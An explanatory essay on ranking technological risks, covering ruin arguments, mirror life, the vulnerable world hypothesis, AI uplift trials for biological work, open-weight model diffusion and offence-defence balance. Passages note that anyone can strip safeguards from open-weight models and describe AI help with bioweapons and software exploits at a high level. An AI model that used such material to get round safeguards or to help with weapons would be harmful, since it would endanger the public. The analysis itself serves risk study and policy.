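Suppose one technology kills 1,000 people every year. Another usually kills nobody, but each year has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. Its expected toll, the average over a very large number of imagined years, is 8,000 deaths a year. By this measure, the second technology is eight times as dangerous, even though it will probably never kill anyone.

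The main argument for ranking technologies this way is that it stops people from ignoring rare disasters. A government that looked only at past deaths would spend its whole budget on the first technology. Beckstead and Ord argue that an existential catastrophe would be so bad that even an extremely small risk of one can carry an unacceptable expected harm. The calculation also stops people from giving far-fetched disasters too much weight. Ranking by worst case alone would put any technology that could conceivably cause extinction above cars and cigarettes, however unlikely that outcome was.

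However, the calculation is only as accurate as the estimated probability. If the chance were one in 10 million instead of one in a million, the expected toll would be 800 and the ranking would reverse. Nobody can tell these two probabilities apart by observation, because a technology with either one would most likely cause no harm for thousands of years. By contrast, officials can count a thousand deaths a year and check whether a new safety rule has reduced the number.

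The figure of 8,000 also counts only the eight billion people alive now, not the later generations who would never be born if everyone died. The physicist Carl Sagan, whom the Future of Humanity Institute quotes, estimated that 500 trillion people might still be born if humanity lasted as long as a typical successful species, about ten million years. If those lives count, a yearly one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected loss of 500 million lives a year instead of 8,000, far more than any ordinary hazard. So the ranking can depend more on the moral question of whether to count future lives than on anything about the technology.

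Expected deaths also leave out benefits. Ambulances kill some pedestrians, but that isn't a reason for hospitals to give them up. The figures are most useful for finding out what a ranking depends on. In this example, the second technology has the higher expected death toll only if the yearly chance of disaster is greater than about one in eight million, which experts could at least debate.

### The ruin argument

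Taleb and colleagues think nobody should do this calculation for risks of ruin, which they distinguish from harm that people can recover from. A gambler who loses half his money can keep playing and may win it back, but one who loses everything has to stop. For humanity, ruin would be extinction or something close to it.

The first part of their argument is about repetition. If an action has a probability *p* of causing ruin, and people take it *n* times, the chance of ruin at some point is:

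1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a risk has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing ruin, taking it once is 99.9% safe. Taking it 100 times gives about a 10% chance of ruin, 1,000 times about 63%, and 3,000 times about 95%. Each decision may look reasonable on its own, and the same reasoning would justify the next. Taleb and colleagues conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

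Second, they measure harm by adding up destruction over all the time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so they count its harm as infinite. Even a tiny probability multiplied by infinite harm is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

Taleb and colleagues reserve strict precaution for risks that have "fat tails" and could also affect the whole world, and accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for the rest. Under strict precaution, the people who propose an action have to show, to near-certainty, that it is safe. Most risks have "thin tails", which means that no single event can dominate the total. Human weight is like this, since no person weighs as much as ten average adults. Wealth has fat tails, since one person can be richer than the poorest two billion. Connections between the parts of a system tend to produce fat tails, because a local failure can spread. Banks became more connected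 in the decades before 2008, and the calm data from those decades misled the people who relied on it.

Taleb and colleagues argue that when ruin is possible, uncertainty is a reason for more caution. They apply this to climate models, though people who distrust the models sometimes take their doubts as a reason to relax. A less reliable forecast means a wider range of outcomes, including more very bad ones. There may be more very good outcomes too, but they can't make up for extinction.

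### How well the argument holds up

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the harm being global, irreversible and repeatedly risked.

Repetition is the easiest of these to overlook. The 63% figure depends on the risk staying the same every time. If engineers learned enough to halve it after each attempt, starting from 1 in 1,000, the total chance of ruin would stay below 1 in 500 however long they continued. The figure also depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose scientists think there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a new crop is disastrous by nature, and that otherwise it is harmless. If farmers planted it 1,000 times, the total chance of disaster would still be 1 in 1,000, because repeated planting doesn't change which kind of crop it is. The risks from a thousand different new crops would be closer to independent.

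A long history of survival can show that a repeated risk is small. Beckstead and Ord calculate that if natural disasters had a 1-in-500 chance of wiping out humanity each century, our species would have had less than a 2% chance of surviving its 200,000 years so far. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years. If they had a 1% chance of destroying civilisation each year, civilisation would still have had about a 45% chance of surviving until now, so its survival is not very reassuring.

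The claim that ruin would do infinite harm is harder to defend. Humanity would presumably die out eventually even without any new technology, so extinction would take away a finite future, although possibly an enormous one. If the harm is finite, probabilities and benefits matter again. Assuming infinite harm also doesn't help anyone choose when every option has some chance of ruin. For example, spraying aerosols might cause a catastrophe, but so might letting the planet keep warming. Taleb and colleagues partly avoid this problem by treating some risks as having practically zero probability, such as the natural variations that the earth has survived for billions of years. But somebody still has to judge which probabilities are close enough to zero, and the argument was supposed to make judgements about probability unnecessary.

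The argument still works if the potential loss is very large rather than infinite and the benefit is modest. It then gives a strong reason for caution, though other reasons could in principle outweigh it.

### Genetically modified crops

Taleb and colleagues applied their argument to nuclear energy and genetically modified (GM) crops. They thought small amounts of nuclear energy were acceptable because scientists have studied the dangers extensively and an accident's effects are much less than global. But they argued that GM crops needed severe limits. GM plants can breed with wild ones, after which nobody can separate them. Almost everyone also eats GM products. In 2014, nearly 90% of corn and 94% of soybeans in the United States were genetically modified. If these crops were harmful, the harm could be everywhere before anyone noticed.

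Defenders of GM crops often point out that farmers have modified plants by selective breeding for thousands of years. Taleb and colleagues answer that breeding happens gradually and in many places, so a harmful variety usually dies out where it began. Genetic engineers can move a gene from a fish to a tomato, and companies can then sell the result across a continent within a few years.

This is a good argument against rapid, worldwide adoption of any new variety, but it doesn't single out genetic engineering. Taleb and colleagues illustrate the danger of monoculture (growing a single crop over large areas) with the Irish potato famine, which involved conventionally bred potatoes. A seed company today can also distribute a conventional variety very widely, and a regulator could restrict a GM crop to a few regions.

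A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that existing GM crops were riskier to human health than conventional ones, and no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused environmental problems. Taleb and colleagues had already argued that past experience can't rule out ruin. That is true, but it doesn't show that ruin is plausible. Someone would have to explain how the spread of a modified plant could end civilisation. Many plants spread without doing that much damage, and maize depends on farmers to plant it. The case for treating GM crops as a ruin risk is therefore weak, although this doesn't show that every future modified organism would be safe.

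### Trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case against heavy precaution in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He objected to "trial without error", a rule under which nobody may try anything new until they can show that it will do no harm. Many dangers become apparent only when people use a technology, so such a rule would prevent the experience that makes technologies safer. The rule would also do harm itself. Patients can die because a regulator blocks a good drug, just as they can die from taking a bad one, but nobody investigates the deaths caused by blocking a drug.

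Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means trying to predict and prevent dangers, with resilience, the ability to recover from them. He generally preferred resilience because people are bad at predicting which dangers will turn out to be real. Money and knowledge help with many kinds of surprises, while a defence against one predicted danger is useless if a different one occurs.

Much of history supports his view, including the rise in British incomes and life expectancy since the nineteenth century. Even Taleb and colleagues agree with him about most things. They praise the internet for growing through small changes tested in real use, and contrast it with a top-down attempt to redesign the US air traffic control system, which cost between $3 billion and $6 billion before officials abandoned it.

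People can learn from an error only if they survive it, notice it and can still do something about it. When harm appears after a long delay, as with CFCs, they may not notice it until the product is in use everywhere. If the first serious error kills most people or permanently changes the world's ecosystems, they can't try again. Resilience can't help either, because it depends on having something left to recover with.

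Engineers can sometimes learn enough from smaller accidents, but with at least one technology the important experiment would itself be the dangerous act.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed building blocks. Mirror life would be an organism made entirely from the opposite forms. None exists, and evolution couldn't produce one from existing life because it would have to reverse every molecule at once. Scientists can already make some mirror molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

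The qualities that make a mirror drug useful could make a mirror bacterium dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and the viruses and many of the predators that kill bacteria also rely on shape. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in December 2024, warned that mirror bacteria might evade many of these defences. Most of the 38 authors had started out sceptical that the risk was serious, and some had seen creating mirror bacteria as a long-term goal.

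They were concerned about every part of destructive power:

- Mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in humans, animals and plants.
- Infected animals could carry them into many different environments.
- Fewer natural enemies could help them persist there, and they would continue to evolve.
- They would reproduce without any further human help.
- Antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could treat the whole natural world.

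The authors said they could not rule out mirror bacteria causing lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. They did not predict this outcome or give it a probability, and they stressed that their analysis was uncertain and that the ability to create such bacteria was probably at least a decade away. They saw little benefit in creating them, because chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror organisms. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that the dangers were not extraordinary. Safeguards could fail through evolution or human error, and someone else could later make a version without them.

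Taleb and colleagues would put the burden of proof in the same place, but the argument holds even if the possible harm is finite. Suppose, for illustration, that a product carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that killed 15% of the world's population. The expected toll would be about 120,000 deaths, which would be hard to justify if companies could make the product another way.

### What scientists disagree about

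One disagreement is about how soon mirror organisms could be made. In January 2025, the UK government's chief scientific adviser chaired an expert roundtable. Its notes, the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), record some consensus that mirror organisms are "at least decades away", though the participants couldn't rule out a breakthrough. Two scientists who co-wrote the *Science* article estimate 10 to 30 years in a piece for Think Global Health. Ting Zhu, a biologist who works on mirror molecules, is more doubtful. In a commentary for *Nature*, Zhu (2025) points out that nobody can yet build even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts, and a mirror version would be far harder.

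Scientists also disagree about how ill mirror bacteria would make people. The mismatch that hides a bacterium from the immune system might also make it less able to cause disease. The UK roundtable concluded that nobody knows how these effects would balance. Zhu adds that some molecules on a bacterium's surface have less uniform handedness than proteins, so a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than experiments on single molecules suggest.

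The most detailed argument is about whether mirror bacteria could survive in the wild, where much of the food would have the wrong handedness. *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, a 2026 preprint, used mathematical models of ecosystems and found that poor nutrition and competition from ordinary organisms would be strong barriers. It concluded that mirror life was highly unlikely to become widely established.

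Five of the *Science* authors and a colleague disputed this in *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”* (Agashe, Binder and colleagues, 2026). A population grows if its members reproduce faster than they die. Mirror bacteria would probably reproduce more slowly than their competitors, but they might also die much more slowly. As an invented example, a species that adds 6% a day by reproducing and loses 3% to death will spread, while one that adds 10% and loses 11% will shrink. According to Agashe and colleagues, many of the preprint's main models assumed that mirror and ordinary bacteria would die at the same rate, which removes the advantage that worries people. When the models included predators that attacked only ordinary bacteria, mirror bacteria could invade.

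The preprint treated that result as a special case, applying mainly to damaged ecosystems or those with unusually strong predators. Agashe and colleagues replied that predators, viruses and rival microbes cause much of the bacterial death in many rich environments. They seem to have the better argument on this point, since a model that leaves out the main proposed advantage can't show that the advantage is too small. The likelihood of an invasion would still depend on the bacterium and the environment, and nobody has a mirror bacterium to measure.

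The preprint also cited the absence of mirror life in nature as evidence that it couldn't persist. This is weak evidence if evolution has no way to produce mirror life. Australia, for example, had no rabbits until people brought them, and they did very well there.

### Prevention or adaptation

International bodies have mostly agreed with the *Science* paper. In February 2026, the WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* described catastrophic harm as plausible and medical treatment as limited. In March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to agree on "red lines" before such organisms become feasible. In July, RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argued that prevention is the only reliable defence, and that the usual approach of watching a technology and managing harms as they appear doesn't apply.

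These endorsements are not entirely independent. The WHO's document relies heavily on the *Science* article. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's Mirror Life Policy Working Group, which is drafting recommendations for governments, has four co-chairs, two of whom signed the article. The number of institutions that agree is therefore less informative than whether the underlying analysis survives criticism.

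Zhu thinks that hard limits on basic research would be premature, and compares them to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity, or molecular cloning before anyone had used it to make insulin. Neither comparison is very convincing. Alternating current can kill people, but it can't reproduce. Scientists did agree to pause some cloning experiments in 1974 while they worked out safety rules, and they still produced insulin in 1978.

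Zhu's positive proposal is stronger. Governments would update the rules as knowledge improved, and the first self-replicating cell assembled from ordinary biological parts would serve as a checkpoint. Since a mirror cell would be much harder to build, Zhu expects that there would still be time to act. This is trial and error that stops short of the dangerous organism. It is safe only if governments can agree on and enforce rules before laboratories get from the checkpoint to a mirror cell. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, from October 2026, reports that progress in synthetic biology and AI is bringing mirror life closer, so it is risky to count on a long gap. Waiting for better evidence is also of limited use because, as the UK roundtable noted, many of the risks won't be understood unless mirror life is created.

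The two sides of the debate over a ban agree on some points. Zhu supports preventing the creation of organisms that could endanger health or the environment. Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions on most mirror molecules, and the UK roundtable warned that a ban on all the research would hold back useful medicines. They disagree about how far short of a complete organism researchers should stop. According to the WHO, some scientists would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would make mirror proteins. Zhu's group has been trying to build a simplified one since 2016 and expects it to speed up the discovery of new drugs. A ban that included mirror ribosomes could delay treatments that patients need, while one limited to mirror bacteria would have very little downside.

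## How many people can use the technology

The number of people who can use a dangerous technology is itself a risk factor. Nobody can make a mirror bacterium today. If only three laboratories learned how, governments could monitor all of them. They could not monitor everyone capable of making it if every biology student learned how, even though the bacterium would be no more harmful.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

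Bostrom makes the best-known version of this argument. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Almost all the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that, always or by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck, not careful policy. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, because they can't un-invent a technology.

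Nick Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had been different and anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

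Szilard could have tried to keep the secret, but other physicists would soon have made the same discovery. He couldn't have persuaded them to stop publishing without telling them why, and that would have spread the secret further. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. Bostrom expects that, even in an optimistic scenario, extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. In his pessimistic scenario, law and order would have broken down completely.

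The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises this story. It holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
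- Limited capacity for global governance. Countries have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital security interests are involved.
- Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls those few the "apocalyptic residual". A Type-1 vulnerability exists if some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, under these conditions, the apocalyptic residual makes civilisational devastation extremely likely. (His other types involve incentives to cause harm and hidden dangers that nobody intends.)

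The more harm a single use of a technology can do, the harder the technology can be to use and still threaten civilisation. Suppose five semi-skilled people could make one bulky, fairly low-yield nuclear bomb in a year. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead produce a pathogen that killed billions in a year, only one group would have to succeed, and he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. At the other extreme, a very easy technology can be a Type-1 vulnerability even if each use does limited harm. If people could make hydrogen bombs at home, one person would struggle to destroy hundreds of cities, but hundreds of people might each destroy one.

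Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A vulnerability can also close, for example if someone invents an affordable defence.

The most controversial part of the paper is the remedy. Bostrom argues that a general ability to cope with Type-1 technologies would require real-time surveillance of everyone in the world. Narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories, would protect only against particular dangers. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that states have caused the deadliest events in history. The Mongol conquests, for example, may have killed more than 10% of the world's population. A world government that could watch everyone might do something similar, with no rivals to stop it. This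 is a serious objection to the remedy, but the vulnerability could still be real.

### The arithmetic of many people

Suppose that *N* people could cause a disaster, and that each of them does so in any given year with probability *p*. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

This is the formula for repeated risks of ruin, with people in place of attempts. If *p* is one in ten million, the results are roughly as follows.

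| People able to cause a disaster | Chance of at least one disaster in a year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 million | 10% | 63% |
| 10 million | 63% | Over 99.9% |

The risk rises in this example only because more people can use the technology. No one is more malicious than anyone else, and the technology is equally destructive in every row.

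The value of *p* is invented, though, and the answer depends heavily on it. With ten million capable people, a *p* of one in a million would make a disaster in any given year almost certain, while a *p* of one in a hundred million would give about a 10% chance. Bostrom doesn't estimate *p*. He thinks a randomly chosen person has some small but appreciable chance of wanting to cause this kind of destruction, because of ideology, revenge, delusion or something else. That is plausible, but both values of *p* could fit that description.

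People's decisions to attack may also not be independent. Bostrom expects that one attack would inspire others, since everyone would then have the idea in mind. If so, attacks would come in clusters, and for a given average number of attacks, there would be more years with none and more years with several. That would slightly reduce the danger from a pathogen that needs only one release, but it could increase the danger from bombs that devastate civilisation only in large numbers.

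*p* is also unlikely to stay the same as *N* grows. The first people who can use a difficult technology are usually specialists with years of training, careers to lose and colleagues who might notice something odd. Some specialists are still dangerous. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. But if a technology becomes easy enough to learn in a month, the new users will include some who learned it in order to do harm.

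Finally, the formula treats every attempt as a success. If only one attempt in a hundred worked, ten million capable people would produce about a 1% chance of disaster a year instead of 63%. Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, but neither caused a catastrophe with them. Their efforts are good evidence that the apocalyptic residual exists, and that wanting such a weapon is far from enough to obtain one.

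### Tacit knowledge

Much of the difference comes from skill. Kathleen Vogel's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* (Belfer Center, 2014) separates explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, which they gain through hands-on work and contact with other scientists. You can read in a bread recipe that you should knead the dough until it is elastic, but you have to handle dough to learn what that feels like.

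Vogel applies the distinction to the dispute over the H5N1 bird flu experiments. A US advisory board first recommended that the scientists leave out details that could help someone repeat the work, then changed its mind, and the scientists published everything. Vogel objects that the board looked only at the written details. It spoke to the two lead scientists, but it didn't visit their laboratories or interview at length the teams who had spent several years doing the experiments. So it had no good way of knowing whether a terrorist group could copy the experiments from a paper. Vogel doesn't show that a group would have failed.

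Weapons programmes provide more direct evidence. The Soviet Union designed an anthrax weapon at an institute in Russia and sent samples and extensive instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. According to *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article by the biodefence researcher Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the factory took five years to achieve production. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them. Even with this help, they needed three more years to adapt the process to their site, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

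These were professionals funded by a superpower, so a small group with the same instructions would presumably do worse. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that some knowledge is held by a team as a whole rather than by any one member, and is lost when the team splits up. Her earlier study, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), looked at the US, Soviet and South African programmes and Aum Shinrikyo, and found that poor organisation and management held back large and small programmes alike. Secrecy makes this worse because people hiding from the police can't easily ask for help.

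This is strong evidence that a published paper isn't enough to make a weapon, but it is weaker evidence about the future, because the Soviet factory did eventually succeed and most of these programmes are decades old. If new tools could teach practical skills or make them unnecessary, the barrier would shrink. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI will do this. She argues that an AI system's instructions only add more explicit knowledge, and that a beginner can't tell when they are wrong.

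### A trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI systems were very good at answering written questions about biology. One of OpenAI's models beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. But a person who can get good answers may still lack the practical skill to use them in a laboratory.

Most earlier tests of AI assistance were written exercises. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one in which RAND asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a 2023 chatbot. The plans made with the chatbot did not differ significantly in quality from those made without it.

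In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work in a real laboratory. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions on how to reach them, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

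On the main measure, completing the three core tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before they stopped. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

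That range includes both no benefit and a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but not against a moderate one.

The details partly support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about tacit knowledge. The models often gave people incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. But 55% of the people without AI learned to keep human cells alive and growing, which experts had expected to be difficult without a mentor. So tacit knowledge may be a much higher barrier for some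 steps than for others.

Results look very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet on eight sets of biological problems. Four of the sets had expert results for comparison, and beginners with AI beat the experts on three of them. AI seems to have removed much of the barrier to knowledge before the barrier to laboratory work.

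Neither experiment measures how likely a real attack would be. Participants in the laboratory trial had it easier in some ways, with a fully equipped laboratory and separate, simplified tasks. But they had only eight weeks, and 40% of the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst the most advanced models could do. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit, human-caused outbreaks would be only about twice as likely, presumably because they expected other obstacles to remain.

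AI models have also improved a great deal since the trial ended in August 2025. That year, as a precaution, OpenAI began treating one of its products as if it could help a novice cause severe biological harm, though the company had no definitive evidence that it could. In its *System Card* (2026), published in September, Anthropic is less tentative, judging that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company thinks, with some uncertainty, that the model can't yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

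These are developers' own judgements and don't show how many more people could succeed, but they suggest that the 2025 trial is out of date as a guide to current models. Anthropic responded by giving the public a version that blocks dangerous biological requests and limiting the less restricted version to vetted users. This lets many people use the technology while far fewer can use its most dangerous abilities, as long as nobody else offers those abilities without the restrictions.

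### How capabilities spread

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first holders to others. It happens when costs fall, when developers release their work openly and when rivals copy it. Nuclear weapons spread mainly by copying and independent effort, and knowledge of how to build them spread much faster than the scarce materials they required. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States. Spies helped, but Bostrom notes that Soviet scientists would have succeeded within another year or two without them.

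AI models don't need rare materials of that kind. When a developer releases an "open-weight" model, it publishes the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model or change it, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. Companies that keep their models closed can block users, fix mistakes and withdraw a model.

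The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of task that models can complete and found a gap of about 4.4 months. The research group Epoch AI puts the average at about four months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it has a reason to understate the gap, but the other estimates are similar.

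Prices are also falling. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model scored three points below the best closed model at 60% of the price. Open models may also be catching up partly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a better one. In July 2026, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were using distillation improperly, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese news report.

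If a closed model gained a dangerous ability tomorrow, its developer's safeguards might therefore limit access to that ability for only three to six months. But these figures describe general ability, and the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla's setup for running it lists at least 64 specialised chips. Open models that fit on a single server score about ten points lower than the best. Someone without the hardware can rent it or pay a company that runs the model, but this leaves records that a private copy would not.

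Developers often judge a release by how much danger it adds to what is already available. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a small trial of whether an early version of its Beam model helped novices plan a biological weapon more than Kimi K3 did. The exercise was on paper only, and the company says the results were not statistically significant. Comparing a model with its rivals is sensible for a single release, but if every developer uses the last open model as the baseline, the total danger can grow substantially through increases that each look small.

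### Offence and defence

A growing number of capable attackers is less worrying if defenders improve at the same time. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticises the urn metaphor because one invention can make another safe. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment could turn a devastating pathogen into a manageable one. The essay also argues that because dangerous inventions are so rare, almost every one must have a possible antidote. That doesn't follow, because even a single dangerous invention might have no antidote, or have one that arrives too late.

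The offence-defence balance is the difficulty of doing harm compared with preventing or limiting it. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) stress that it depends on who is attacking, how, and what they want. People sometimes express the balance as a ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spends $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe's main point is that this ratio can change when both sides spend more.

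A wall along a whole border costs twice as much as a wall along half of it but is far more than twice as useful, because invaders can go around the shorter wall. Before the Second World War, France fortified part of its eastern border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army avoided the fortifications by going through Belgium. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France might have done better if France and Germany had both had twice the resources.

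They apply the same reasoning to software. Attackers look for flaws that defenders haven't found, and defenders look for flaws so that they can fix them. Suppose a program has *V* flaws, attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, all at random. The expected number that only the attackers know about is:

*A* × (1 − *D*/*V*)

When attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws, the extra effort helps attackers at first and defenders later. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the defenders will on average have found one of the attackers' ten, which leaves the attackers nine to use. If each side finds 50, the attackers are left with an average of 25. If each finds 90, the average falls back to nine, and if each finds all 100, the attackers have none left.

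This deliberately simple model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers add them all the time. It also treats a flaw as harmless once defenders find it, although many organisations are slow to install updates. But attackers and defenders who use similar tools will probably find many of the same flaws, which favours defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that automated searches could help either side in the short term, but would favour defenders if they could find most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

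This only helps people who look for flaws and fix them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that if attackers invest and a company doesn't, the attackers gain the advantage. AI could therefore make a large technology company safer while making a small hospital with old computers more vulnerable.

Defence may be harder in biology than in software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI could increase it. A software company can send the same fix to millions of computers overnight, but a new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and delivered to each person. Having a better AI model than the attacker may not help defenders enough. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable model that can't find a cure for a toxic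 agent designed with a weaker one. In that case, a delay of a few months before the weaker model spreads would help only if people used the time to prepare.

The difference also affects what researchers should publish. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that openness usually helps defenders of software, because flaws are hard to hide and outsiders can help fix them. An army that published a map of its minefields, by contrast, would learn little from outsiders.

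### AI and software flaws in 2026

Software is now the best place to see how widely available AI affects attackers and defenders, partly because tacit laboratory skills don't matter there. OpenAI (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Someone using a model with the second ability needs a motive and access, but not much skill.

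The ability to find flaws in software is also useful for defence. Anthropic lets every user of Claude Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, but blocks many other requests related to hacking. It also sells business customers a tool that scans their code and suggests fixes for people to review. This seems a reasonable way to favour defenders, since attackers often can't read a company's source code. The advantage is smaller for open-source software, which anyone can read.

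Strict limits on access can hurt defenders too. When attackers targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it asked closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. @IT reports that the company defended itself with GLM, a Chinese open-weight model that had no such restrictions. This one incident doesn't show that open models help defenders more often than attackers. To find that out, someone would have to count the serious flaws defenders fixed before anyone exploited them, including in organisations that can't afford a security team.

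## Unpredictable breakthroughs

People who defend software can look for the same flaws as attackers, but it is much harder to prepare for something that nobody has invented yet. An unexpected, dangerous breakthrough could arrive before anyone has built a defence, written a law or noticed the danger.

### Whether, when, how large and what for

People may not know whether or when a breakthrough will happen, how large it will be, or what anyone could use it for. Someone can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another. For instance, nobody knows whether anyone will ever make a mirror bacterium, but biologists have worked out a good deal about what one might do.

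Nuclear energy is the classic example of a breakthrough whose timing surprised experts. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the most distinguished nuclear physicist of his day, gave a speech dismissing the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Bostrom describes how Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper, went for a walk in annoyance, and thought of the chain reaction on the way. The first atomic bomb exploded less than twelve years later. Rutherford was right about the methods available in 1933, which used far more energy than they released, but he wrongly assumed that nobody would find a better one. Even Szilard didn't know which element would work until after chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938.

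The scientists behind the 1954 Castle Bravo test knew what they were building and when they would detonate it, but not how powerful it would be. They had calculated that their hydrogen bomb would release as much energy as 6 million tonnes of TNT, with a likely range of 4 to 8 million, but it released as much as 15 million. They had assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, would contribute to the explosion, but the other, lithium-7, contributed more. The blast destroyed much of the test equipment, and fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

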